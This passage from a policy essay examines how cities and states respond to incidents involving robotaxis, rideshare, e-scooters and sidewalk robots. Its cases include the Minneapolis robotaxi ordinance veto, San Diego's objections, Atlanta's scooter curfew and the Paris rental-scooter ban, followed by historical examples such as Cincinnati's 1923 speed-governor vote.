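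The ban also makes passengers' trips longer, and some will choose a human driver who can take the freeway. It is unclear whether that makes them less safe, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison. The DMV had good reason to stop the cars while it examined a failed repair, but the longer the ban lasts, the stronger the case for publishing a standard for ending it. As of 18 November the ban was still in force, and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

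## What cities have tried: ordinances, vetoes and sidewalk permits

The California DMV could close the freeways to Waymo because it had issued the company's permits. Most city councils have no such power, but several have tried to regulate robotaxis anyway. Incidents may have caused these attempts, or they may have given councillors arguments for rules they wanted for other reasons, mainly to protect drivers' jobs. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations. In Minneapolis and San Diego, the first demands for rules came after the news that Waymo was coming, but before either city had a robotaxi service.

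### Minneapolis

Waymo had no track record in Minneapolis when the city council took up driverless cars in 2026, because its few test cars there carried no customers.

Minnesota has no law on driverless cars, and officials disagree about whether they are allowed. Most of the state's driving laws assume a person in the car who can answer for a crash or a traffic stop. State senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting statewide rules, thinks these laws already keep empty cars off the road, while some council members think companies can do as they like. It is also unclear whether a city may regulate the cars.

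In the spring, the legislature considered two bills that could have settled the matter, but passed neither. House File 3513 would have stopped every city from regulating autonomous vehicles. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, supported it in *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* (2026), calling the technology "safety-enhancing". The City of Minneapolis (2026) wrote to the committee to oppose the ban on local rules. A rival bill by Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues (2026), *H. F. No. 4216*, would have required a licensed person in the driver's seat and created an advisory board on the cars' effect on labour and small businesses. It had stalled by the end of March, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026).

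Supporters on the city council then gave notice on 11 June of an ordinance with four main terms:

- A licensed driver, called a human monitor, must sit in the driver's seat of every autonomous vehicle that a company runs commercially, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator.
- The company must pay the monitor at least the minimum wage.
- The company must get a licence from the city.
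- The rules take effect in October 2027.

Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban, and the arithmetic supports that description. If a car completed two trips an hour, paying the monitor the city's minimum wage of about $16 an hour would add about $8 to the cost of each trip. The company would also be paying for the sensors and software meant to replace the driver.

#### The hearing

At a public hearing on 22 September, ride-hail drivers told the council they feared for their jobs. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026), Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, said his earnings went on rent, groceries and other family expenses. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, said drivers sometimes cancelled on him suddenly and that he might choose a driverless car instead. Other speakers cited Waymo's figures from other cities as evidence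 that the cars were safer than human drivers.

Phoenix Stremski, who owns a Tesla with automated driving features, said it tried to steer her into a ditch during road construction. A private Tesla needs its owner to watch the road, so her experience is not evidence about Waymo's cars. Using it to judge Waymo would resemble the experiments in which people expected one algorithm to fail after reading about another's mistake.

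Robin Wonsley, a council member and one of the ordinance's sponsors, cited the threat to drivers' jobs as one of her reasons. She also wanted more safety information, and listed incidents in other cities where Waymo cars had caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and passed stopped school buses.

Both sides therefore relied on evidence from other places, some of which applies to Minneapolis better than the rest. If Waymo's software handles a power cut badly in San Francisco, it will probably do the same in Minnesota. Crash rates depend much more on local conditions, and none of the four cities in the IIHS study has winters like those in Minneapolis. Waymo's average crash rate elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against the unions' argument that the cars can't cope with severe weather, though it suggests that they would be safer than human drivers on dry summer streets.

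#### Did the remedy fit the incidents?

A monitor would have helped with most of the problems Wonsley listed. A person in the driver's seat can move a stalled car out of a junction or away from a fire engine, and can stop for a school bus if they are alert. Uber's operator in Tempe was not paying attention, and it is hard to keep watching a machine that rarely makes a mistake.

Requiring a paid person in every car also preserves driving jobs, which the ordinance's supporters openly said they wanted. A council concerned only with stalled cars could have required less, such as having an employee reach any stalled car within ten minutes. Supporters relied partly on a report by North Star Policy Action, a union-backed think tank, which estimated that about 12,000 ride-hail drivers in Minnesota earn $209 million a year. That is about $17,400 each, so many of them probably drive part time. A state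 study found that 61% of the drivers are immigrants.

How many drivers would lose work, and how soon, is uncertain. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to have about 8% of the American ride-hail market by 2030, according to Rogelberg. At that share, most drivers would still have customers, but the losses would be concentrated in the cities where the cars operate.

Waymo's state and local policy manager, Adam Lane, pointed out that nearly 500 people died in crashes in Minnesota in 2024. Those deaths show how much harm human drivers do, but a robotaxi service in Minneapolis could prevent only a small part of it. Many of the deaths happened on rural roads far from any likely service area, and it isn't yet clear from Waymo's data whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile.

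#### The vote and the veto

The ordinance left committee on 29 September by 7 votes to 4 and passed the full council on 1 October by 7 to 6. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted no, objected that the sponsors had refused to wait for a research report that the council expected from city staff that month. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day and told a local television station that the rules didn't make sense (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). His spokesperson had already called them "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take the power away from the city (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*).

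Frey had a precedent for this worry. In 2024 the council overrode his veto with ten votes and set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. Both companies threatened to leave, and the legislature replaced the ordinance with a statewide pay rule that cities can't change.

The council needs nine of its 13 votes to override a veto. On 15 October the sponsors again got seven, having won nobody over since the 1 October vote. Five members voted against and one opponent was absent. Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), the notes to a Minneapolis politics podcast whose hosts sympathise with the drivers, reports both votes.

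The sponsors were two votes short. One opponent, council member Linea Palmisano, said the measure felt "more like saving a particular job" than regulating vehicles for the whole city. She did not think local government should protect a job, but she thought the city could discuss how a new type of business operates. A serious incident in Minneapolis might have given members like her a reason to support some regulation, though not necessarily this measure, since they could have voted for a narrower rule on stalled cars.

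The sponsors said they would try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Neighbouring St. Paul authorised a study, as Pofahl (2026) reported in *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. The state may act before either city does. According to Mill City Hall, the governor's advisory council has recommended a law that would permit the cars without local regulation or protection for workers. If the legislature passes it, Minneapolis will lose the power that Frey hoped to protect with his veto.

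### San Diego

San Diego could not pass an ordinance like this because California reserves the decision for the state, so its officials could only object. In early November 2025, Waymo announced that it would bring its service to the city the following year. On 19 November, the taxi committee of the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) voted to oppose the expansion (Times of San Diego, 2025).

The committee's chair, city council member Sean Elo-Rivera, said his "chief concern" was people who feed their families by driving, according to OB Rag's *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (2025). In KPBS's report on the full board's later 12–1 vote, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, he said malfunctions and public safety had prompted him, and the report went on to describe KitKat's death. Both reasons may be sincere, but the cat had died about 500 miles away, and his committee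 acted when local drivers learned that they would have a new competitor.

The transit system, which runs the region's buses and trolleys, had its own reason to want a say. It also regulates taxis for ten cities in the county, and its rules apply to taxi drivers but not to Waymo. Mikhail Hussein, president of the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, called this unfair competition. San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, welcomed Waymo.

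Besides asking the state for a local veto, the board supported a ban on driverless cars at San Diego's airport. The ban was the more practical request because it didn't require a new state law. Airports generally decide which commercial vehicles may pick up passengers at their terminals, so a local body could have refused Waymo there.

Waymo got its final approval in August 2026, and the city council responded on 14 September with a unanimous resolution asking the legislature and the governor to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (*City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, Voice of San Diego, 2026). The council also called for worker protections and backed a bill in Congress on how robotaxi companies should coordinate with emergency services.

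Supporters could present the resolution as protecting jobs or public safety. The sponsors' statement in KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) is about the thousands of San Diegans who drive for a living, while Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) emphasizes driverless taxis that had impeded first responders in recent months. Such incidents may have made a unanimous vote easier, since a council member who doesn't want to protect taxi drivers from competition can still vote to keep streets clear for ambulances. The resolution also had no legal force, so it imposed no burden on anyone.

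#### The trolley crossing

On 17 November 2026, the day the DMV announced Waymo's freeway ban, a driverless Waymo got stuck on the trolley tracks at a crossing near San Diego's County Center/Little Italy station. The gates came down, the warning lights flashed, and the car reversed through the lowered gate to get clear. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* lists damage to the barrier and no collision with a train.

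Breaking through the gate was probably the right thing to do. Rail-safety groups tell drivers trapped on a crossing to do the same, because a broken gate matters much less than a collision. The car's mistake was being on the tracks at all. Human drivers also get stuck on crossings, so a regulator would need to know whether this was a rare misjudgement or something every Waymo might do at a crossing with that layout.

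Transport officials renewed their call for local control the next day (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The transit system had already raised its worry about blocked trolleys with the CPUC, and the crossing incident gave it a concrete example. The incident also fits the transit system's argument for local control much better than KitKat's death did, because the agency knows its own crossings and could suggest which ones the cars should avoid. But it came a year after the taxi committee's vote, so it can't have caused the original demand.

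### Boston and New York

Boston considered a rule like Minneapolis's in 2025, although Rogelberg wrote that no other American city had proposed one. After Waymo had mapped the city with people at the wheel, councillors proposed requiring a "human safety specialist" in commercial driverless cars and a study of the cars' effects. The Teamsters supported the proposal. It had not become law by 1 October 2026, when Shaffer told the Minneapolis council that no city in the country had such a requirement.

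Opponents of robotaxis did better in New York, where state law still requires a driver. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxi services outside New York City, and in February she withdrew the plan for lack of support in the legislature. Unions continue to resist any expansion.

These opponents had an easier task than Wonsley. Driverless service stays illegal in New York until the legislature changes the law, so they only had to stop a bill. Opponents in Minneapolis had to pass an ordinance and then find nine votes to override a veto. A city or state whose law already requires a driver can therefore keep robotaxis out by doing nothing, even without an incident.

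### Who is on each side

The same groups appear in most of these disputes, and each relies on a different kind of evidence.

| Group | What it usually wants | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Teamsters, ride-hail and taxi drivers | A person in every car, or a local veto | Lost income and incidents in other cities |
| Transit agencies | A say in where the cars run | Blocked buses and trolleys |
| Firefighters | Cars that stay out of the way | Blocked streets and stalled cars |
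| Robotaxi companies | One set of rules for a whole state or country | Crash rates |
| Organisations of blind people | A service they can use soon | Drivers who refuse guide dogs |
| Mothers Against Drunk Driving | More driverless cars | Deaths caused by human drivers |

Drivers are the most persistent opponents because they know what they stand to lose. The people a safer fleet would spare from a crash don't know who they are, so they can't turn up at a hearing. The companies speak for them, but listeners discount the companies' arguments because the companies also want the fares.

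Jennifer Dunnam, who leads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, acknowledged the drivers' fears but opposed a blanket ban. She told the Minneapolis council that many members had ridden in automated cars in other cities and found the benefits "more than theoretical". Minnesota's human rights department had reached a settlement with Lyft that year over discrimination against a blind rider with a service dog. Dunnam's argument doesn't depend on crash rates, so it may be more persuasive to a council that distrusts the company's figures.

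Other disability advocates want more regulation. In San Diego, the city's Accessibility Advisory Board sent a letter, *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), urging officials to make sure that Waymo's arrival didn't worsen existing inequities for disabled and older people. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in disability, since removing the driver means nobody can refuse a guide dog or help fold a wheelchair.

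Groups that campaign for safer streets don't all take the companies' side either. The one in Santa Monica thought more Waymos would help. The cycling group BikeMN, in its *Connected and autonomous vehicles policy position*, supports a gradual introduction and wants the software to be the best driver on the road, not just better than the average person. It also objects that companies' testing and marketing focus mainly on the safety of the people inside the cars.

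Emergency services have less of a vested interest in the outcome than drivers or companies, so their complaints deserve more weight. Firefighters belong to a union too, but robotaxis don't threaten their jobs. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though they may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

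### Sidewalk robots

San Francisco's supervisors could not regulate robotaxis, but they controlled the sidewalks. In 2017 several companies were testing delivery robots there, wheeled boxes up to about the size of a shopping trolley that carry food to customers. Supervisor Norman Yee proposed banning them because he feared they would endanger children, older people and disabled people. He had no incident like KitKat's death or the dragging of a pedestrian to cite, and his argument was mostly about what might happen.

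In December 2017 the board settled on permits so restrictive that they came close to a ban:

- A company could have at most three robots, and the whole city at most nine.
- The robots had to stay in industrial districts with few pedestrians.
- They could go no faster than 3 mph.
- A person had to stay within 30 feet of each one.
- The permits covered testing, not ordinary commercial deliveries.

The same body later needed the legislature's help to respond to an incident involving a cat, but here it acted without an incident because it had the power to regulate and a sponsor with a proposal. The robots also had few local defenders, since nobody yet relied on them to get to work.

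Like a ban, the cap kept the city from learning whether Yee's fear was justified. Nine slow robots in industrial districts, each with a minder, could never cover enough busy sidewalk to test it. A larger trial with a required count of collisions and blocked wheelchairs would have given the board rates for both to consider later.

Chicago's council authorised a pilot programme for sidewalk robots in 2022, and companies including Coco and Serve later put them on the streets. In late 2025, a resident of the Lincoln Park neighbourhood started a petition asking the city to pause the programme until it published data on safety and accessibility. The campaign also invited people to report collisions and near misses. Such reports can reveal a kind of failure that the companies haven't mentioned, but people who dislike the robots are the most likely to submit them. The city also can't calculate a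 rate from the reports without knowing how far the robots travel, a figure it can require from the companies as a condition of their permits.

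## Earlier street technologies: speed governors, ride-hailing and scooters

City officials had to respond to deaths caused by new kinds of vehicle long before the first robotaxi. Disputes over cars in the 1920s, ride-hailing in 2014 and rented electric scooters from 2019 ended very differently. One death in San Francisco led to a lasting state law within a year, while Cincinnati's voters rejected a limit on cars in a year when crashes killed 103 people there.

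### Cincinnati's speed governor, 1923

The historian Peter Norton told 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that by 1923 cars were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year, three-quarters of them pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians killed in cities were under 16, according to the same programme. Cincinnati's 103 deaths, reported by Cincinnati Magazine, come to about 25 per 100,000 residents, roughly twice today's national rate.

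The campaign there grew out of years of deaths rather than a single crash. Drivers mostly ignored the city's 1917 speed limits of 8 mph downtown and 15 mph in residential areas. In June 1922 a committee began collecting signatures for an ordinance that would have required every car in the city to carry a governor, a mechanical device that shut off the engine at 25 mph. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs favoured governors and 161 opposed them, though the limits they suggested averaged about 35 mph.

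The committee consisted of a lawyer, two railway men, a letter carrier and the president of a rubber company. All of its money, $1,392.66, came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit and slightly injured a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012) attributes the proposal to residents' outrage at the number of children killed. Cincinnati Magazine found no public statement of the committee members' motives, but their advertisements told voters that the measure could save their children's lives. About 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed the petition, according to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007).

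The opponents raised $7,365.50, roughly $140,000 in today's money, from 2,200 donors. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council joined them. They warned that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also rightly objected that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed. A congressman predicted that the courts would throw the ordinance out as unreasonable.

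Voters rejected the ordinance by 92,427 to 14,012, so at least two-thirds of the people who had signed the petition didn't vote for the ordinance. Some may have stayed at home or been ineligible, and others probably changed their minds once the opponents had explained what it would mean for anyone with a car. The opponents spent more than five times as much as the supporters, but advertising alone seems unlikely to explain a margin of 78,000 votes.

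#### The industry's response

Norton argues that the Cincinnati vote, more than any other event, convinced car makers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to change how people thought about streets. Until then, most people thought streets were for everyone, and courts, police and newspapers mostly blamed drivers when a car hit somebody. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes a Chicago judge's ruling that the city's streets do not belong to "the automobilists".

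The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, then analysed the completed forms and sent back its findings for publication. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. The Chicago Motor Club said reckless pedestrians caused "almost 90%" of collisions.

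Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, suspected that these figures were a smokescreen, and wrote that accident statistics were "a matter of the viewpoint of the statistician". His complaint is much weaker against Waymo's figures, which outside researchers have checked against police records, but the 1920s show how much crash statistics depend on who classifies the crashes.

In January 1925 Los Angeles began requiring people downtown to cross at crosswalks and obey traffic signals. Other cities copied the law, and its restrictions on pedestrians eventually spread across the country. Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, had written the ordinance for a traffic commission led by a regional sales manager for the car maker Studebaker. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules. Police then blew whistles at offenders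 and let bystanders laugh at them, which worked better than arrests.

Norton's account may overstate the industry's influence. He acknowledges that friendly newspaper coverage in Los Angeles could have reflected what readers already thought, and the lopsided vote in Cincinnati suggests that many people there wanted cars more than they feared them. Whatever the reason, Cincinnati never adopted speed governors, and its annual deaths from car crashes rose to 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. The new division of the street also lasted, with cars on the roadway and people at the crossings.

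### An Uber driver between fares, 2013

On New Year's Eve 2013, a driver hit six-year-old Sofia Liu, her mother and her younger brother as they crossed a street in San Francisco's Tenderloin district, killing Sofia. The driver had Uber's app open and was waiting for a ride request. By some accounts he was looking at his phone, 48 Hills reported.

Uber said it was not liable because the driver had no passenger and was not on his way to one. The company's position depended on a rule that was only three months old. In September 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had become responsible for ride-hailing firms, which it called transportation network companies. It required them to carry $1 million of insurance per incident, but only while a driver was "providing TNC services", according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2014). A driver's evening had three parts,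 and the rule plainly covered two of them:

1. The app is on and the driver has not accepted a ride. The companies assumed that the driver's own car insurance applied.
2. The driver has accepted a ride and is going to collect the passenger. The company's $1 million policy applied.
3. The passenger is in the car. The company's policy applied here too.

Personal car insurance is not meant for commercial driving (Insurance Journal, *Transportation Network Companies, Uber Gap Worries Insurers*, 2014), so a driver in the first part might have had no cover. Even if the personal policy did pay, California required it to cover only $15,000 of liability. Sofia's family already had medical bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *How Dolan Law Firm Changed California Rideshare Law* (Dolan, 2025), an account by the family's lawyer.

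Statistics had almost no part in the debate, because people didn't need to know how often ride-hailing drivers hit pedestrians to see that the victims might not be compensated. The gap in coverage affected every driver waiting for a request, much as a software fault affects every car in a fleet.

#### Who wanted the gap closed

The family sued Uber in late January 2014, and about six months after the crash they went to the state capitol to support AB 2293, an insurance bill. Sofia's mother, Ang Liu, described the night of the crash to legislators (ABC7 News, *Ride-sharing insurance hearing takes place in Sacramento*).

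Insurers also had reason to want a clear rule, since they risked paying for commercial driving that they had never priced. The bill would also have put ride-hailing on the same footing as taxis, which mattered to people who thought the new companies were competing unfairly. Almost every business group in Cincinnati had opposed the safety measure there, but this time a large industry stood to benefit from one.

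Three state bodies could address the gap. The insurance department could investigate, and it held a hearing on 21 March 2014. The CPUC could rewrite its rule, and it proposed to do so despite opposition from Uber and Lyft, according to the law firm Best Best & Krieger. The legislature could pass a statute to settle the matter.

Uber acted before any of them. On 14 March, a week before the hearing, it announced that it would cover drivers between fares for damage that their personal policies didn't pay for, according to an editor's note to Dolan (2014), in *The “Sharing Economy”*. The company could have done this before the crash, but a lawsuit, bad publicity and the prospect of a stricter law made it worth doing in March.

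#### The 2014 law

AB 2293 became law before the end of the year. It requires $1 million of primary insurance, which pays first, from the moment a driver accepts a ride until the passenger gets out. While the driver waits for a request, the minimum is $50,000 for one injured person, $100,000 for several and $30,000 for property damage. The California Department of Insurance noted that the Liu crash had happened in this waiting period. The companies must also tell drivers what insurance they provide and where that coverage ends.

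California still sets different insurance requirements for ride-hailing before and after a driver accepts a ride. The rule has probably lasted because it solved a problem that was easy to explain, at a cost the companies could pass on in fares. It also left them free to keep growing.

AB 2293 settled who pays after a crash like this one but didn't make one less likely. Drivers find work by watching an app, so if the driver was looking at his phone, he may have been doing what the service required. The legislature dealt with the insurance gap because the crash had exposed it beyond dispute, while the cause of the driver's inattention was still before the courts.

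The same commission now decides whether robotaxis may carry paying passengers. This gap can't arise with them, because a robotaxi has no driver who is off duty between fares.

### Electric scooters after 2018

In 2017 the company Bird began leaving rental electric scooters on the pavements of Santa Monica, and rivals such as Lime followed. A rider unlocks a scooter with a phone, rides it for a mile or so and leaves it wherever the trip ends. Bird put its first scooters in Nashville and Atlanta in May 2018 without asking for permission. Both cities controlled their pavements, so they could make the companies apply for local permits, which San Francisco cannot do with Waymo.

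#### Nashville

On 16 May 2019 a car hit Brady Gaulke, 26, while he was riding a scooter in central Nashville, and he died three days later. Police said he had turned improperly from the pavement into the car's path, according to VUMC News, published by Vanderbilt University's hospital.

The hospital was treating one or two people with scooter injuries a day. Streetsblog USA's *Scoot Over* (2019), which criticised the city's response, pointed out that car crashes in the surrounding county injured 9,146 people in 2018, about 25 a day, and killed 78. These figures don't show whether scooters or cars were more dangerous, because they don't account for the number of trips, and people made far more by car. The hospital's doctors found that only a few of the scooter injuries involved a car.

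Gaulke's family started a petition to outlaw scooters. On 23 May Mayor David Briley gave the seven companies 30 days to address the problems, and in June he asked city lawyers to draft a ban. The city had also received 630 complaints in the scheme's first year, mostly from people who wanted scooters removed from where riders had left them. Five companies offered free helmets, more training and a cap on numbers, and Bird and Lime halved their fleets before the council voted.

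The council could have ended the scheme but kept it under tighter rules. In July it voted 29–0, with four abstentions, for a compromise that required companies to halve their fleets, banned rentals after 10 pm on weekdays and 11 pm at weekends, and would eventually limit the city to three operators (WPLN, 2019). In late August it rejected a complete ban by 24 votes to 7, according to NewsChannel 5's *Metro Council votes to keep reduced number of electric scooters in Nashville*. Some members argued that people who couldn't afford cars needed the scooters and that July's rules were already helping.

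Much of the package had little to do with how Gaulke died. Each company had to employ two people for every 100 scooters to deal with blocked pavements and complaints, and the city set up a hotline for reporting scooters that obstructed disabled people. These measures were reasonable responses to a year of complaints, but they would not have prevented a collision between a scooter and a car.

#### Atlanta

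Three scooter riders died in Atlanta between May and July 2019, all after 9 pm and all in collisions with motor vehicles. A speeding SUV hit one, another fell under a bus, and a hit-and-run driver struck the third. On 25 July, after two of the deaths, Mayor Keisha Lance Bottoms ordered officials to stop accepting scooter permit applications. A fourth rider died in a suburb on 6 August. Two days later the mayor banned rentals between 9 pm and 4 am.

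Atlanta had better data than most cities, because its January 2019 rules made the companies report trips and crashes. The City of Atlanta's *Mobility & Safety Town Hall Meeting* (2019) published the totals, from which the crash rate follows:

| Month in 2019 | Trips | Reported crashes | Crashes per million trips | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 317,000 | 40 | 126 | 0 |
| March | 363,000 | 48 | 132 | 0 |
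| April | 504,000 | 63 | 125 | 0 |
| May | 528,000 | 62 | 117 | 1 |
| June | 576,000 | 73 | 127 | 0 |
| July | 608,000 | 48 | 79 | 2 |

July, the month that led to the freeze and the curfew, had the most deaths but, according to the companies' reports, the lowest crash rate. Crash reports from users are incomplete, and two deaths in one month can easily be chance.

The death rate gave officials a better reason to worry. The city noted that scooters accounted for only 3 of its 44 traffic deaths that year, but riders covered very little distance. If the average trip was 1.1 miles, as in 2023, they travelled about 3.3 million miles in those six months, which gives a rate of roughly 90 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for all American road traffic is about 1.1. With only three deaths, the true scooter rate could be as low as 19, which is still much worse than driving. In the robotaxi disputes,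 by contrast, an incident causes alarm even though the rate is reassuring.

The mayor justified the curfew by saying of the deaths, "They all occurred after sunset" (Insurance Journal, 2019). The suburban rider had died at about 6:30 in the morning after running a red light (Deere, 2019, *Atlanta officials*), and the curfew wouldn't have prevented that death. The pattern among the three deaths within the city was worth taking seriously. If a quarter of all rides were during the ban's hours, all three deaths would have fallen in those hours by chance only 1 time in 64.

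But a rider who can't rent a scooter at night may walk instead, which is also dangerous. Twelve pedestrians had died in Atlanta that year by the city's August meeting. Two of the city's three scooter deaths happened after police began enforcing a ban on riding on pavements. The ban may have pushed riders into traffic, but two deaths are too few to show that it did.

Officials called the curfew temporary, and Lime accepted it on that basis. It has lasted more than five years, though the council has shortened it over time. In December 2022 the council moved its start from 9 pm to midnight, after requests from people who worked late in restaurants, construction and other jobs. *Shared Micromobility Program Overview* (Finch, 2024), a presentation by the city's scooter coordinator, reports that by June 2024 riders had made 392,757 trips between 9 pm and midnight, nearly 14% of the total. In November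 2024 the council cut the curfew to two hours, from 2 am to 4 am, over objections from the police.

Council member Amir Farokhi said of the curfew that "the logic never really held", because the city banned one vulnerable way of travelling at night and left others alone, FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta City Council approves reducing scooter, e-bike curfew* reported. Between January 2023 and mid-2024, two people died on rented scooters or bikes in about 3 million trips, compared with three in 2.9 million trips before the curfew. These numbers are too small to show whether the curfew prevented deaths.

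#### Paris

The best-known scooter victim in Paris was a 32-year-old Italian pedestrian named Miriam. Just after midnight on 14 June 2021, a scooter carrying two women hit her on a stretch of the Seine's bank reserved for pedestrians. The riders fled, and she died two days later. The Local's *Two held as Paris pedestrian dies after being hit by electric scooter* (2021) described the death as reviving an existing debate in the city.

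In 2022 people took about 20 million trips on Paris's 15,000 rented scooters. The city recorded 459 accidents that year, three of them fatal, according to DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023). Those figures include private scooters and similar vehicles, so three deaths in 20 million trips overstates the risk of the rented ones. Even so, that rate is about a seventh of Atlanta's 2019 rate per trip. Paris adopted the harsher rule, though these rates, each based on only three deaths, give no reason to think its scheme was more dangerous.

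Mayor Anne Hidalgo favoured removing the scooters, which she called a "source of tension and worry". She could have decided the matter at city hall, because the operators' contracts were due to expire at the end of August 2023, but in January she announced a public vote, which the city held on 2 April. Opponents complained of danger, conflict over public space and batteries that wore out quickly, according to the International Observatory on Participatory Democracy's *Almost 90% of voters have decided to remove electric scooters*.

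In the Paris referendum, 89% voted to remove rental e-scooters. Bairin and Ataman reported in *Paris residents vote in favor of banning rental electric scooters* that turnout was 7.46%, or about 103,000 of 1.38 million registered voters. Roughly 92,000 votes, from fewer than 7% of the electorate, therefore decided the result. Carey (2023) noted in *Paris votes to ban rental e-scooters* that the vote was not legally binding, but Mayor Anne Hidalgo promised to respect it. The ban took effect on 1 September 2023.

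Low turnout doesn't prove that the result was unrepresentative, and everyone on the register could vote. But people who disliked the rental scooters had a stronger reason to vote than people who rented one now and then, and tourists could not vote at all. For similar reasons, a local referendum on robotaxis may not match the opinion polls. The ban also didn't cover private scooters, which can kill a walker on the riverbank just as easily.

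### Deaths, gaps and power

| Dispute | Deaths at the time | Who could decide | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati, 1923 | 103 in the year | Voters | Governors set to 25 mph | Rejected |
| Sofia Liu, 2013–14 | 1 | Legislature, CPUC | Insurance between fares | Adopted, and still the basis of the law |
| Nashville, 2019 | 1 | City council | Ban on rented scooters | Rejected in favour of smaller fleets and a curfew |
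| Atlanta, 2019 | 4, including 1 in a suburb | Mayor, then council | Ban on rentals at night | Adopted, later cut from seven hours to two |
| Paris, 2021–23 | 1 in the best-known case, 3 in 2022 | Mayor, after an advisory vote | Ban on rented scooters | Adopted |

In these cases, more deaths did not lead to more regulation. Cincinnati had by far the most, 103, and adopted no rule, while one death in San Francisco led to a statute. Research on mass shootings found a similar pattern, in which legislators responded to a few shocking deaths and barely at all to the many ordinary ones. The Cincinnati campaign had a ready proposal and a binding vote, but the city's deaths never became a single event, so the campaign lacked two items on the focusing-event checklist, suddenness and a visible victim.

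Legal authority doesn't explain the outcomes either, because somebody had the power to adopt the proposal in all five disputes, but it does explain how quickly governments responded. Atlanta's mayor acted two days after the fourth death because the scooter companies needed her city's permits, whereas AB 2293 took most of a year to get through the legislature.

A clear gap in regulation matters most for whether a rule fits the problem and lasts. AB 2293 specified who pays when a driver is waiting for a fare, which was exactly the question the crash had raised. Atlanta based its curfew on a pattern in three deaths, and council members gradually dismantled it as late-shift workers explained how it hurt them. A rule can pass without a clear gap, though. Paris banned rented scooters over a loose collection of complaints, none of which pointed to a specific defect.

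These cases suggest that regulation also depends on how many organised people would lose something they already use. Cincinnati's motorists, businesses and labour leaders expected to lose from governors, and they turned out in large numbers. Nashville's council heard from people who depended on scooters and from companies willing to shrink their fleets. In Paris, riders took 20 million trips a year but few of them voted, and the companies' contracts were already about to end. If the pattern holds, strict limits on robotaxis will be easier to pass before a city's residents rely on them, which is also when there is the least local evidence about the cars' safety.

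These five disputes are a small and biased sample, since a proposed rule made each one well known. Most road deaths lead to no proposal. Cars hit and killed five pedestrians in Atlanta during roughly the same three months as the scooter deaths, but the mayor's curfew applied only to scooters.

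## Rules written after disasters: were they good rules?

A rule that a legislature passes because of a death is not necessarily a good one. There are few figures for judging most of the rules on scooters and ride-hailing. Three US federal laws, on medicines, airline pilots and trains, followed much deadlier events, and researchers and regulators have had years to study the results.

### The drug law of 1938

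Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article for the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

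The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the product only because the name "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft it, explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* why it took five years to pass. Nearly every congressional district had a business that the bill would affect, newspapers feared for their advertising revenue, and most of the public never heard of it. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

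Cavers thought that some new law would have passed anyway, but he held the deaths "directly responsible" for the section that made companies show a new drug was safe before they sold it. Earlier drafts had no such section, and he thought it quite possible that the poisonings would have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. His drafting group had kept to policing after the event, partly because a broader licensing system had no political chance in 1933. The disaster therefore changed the law's content as well as its timing.

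#### How officials used the deaths

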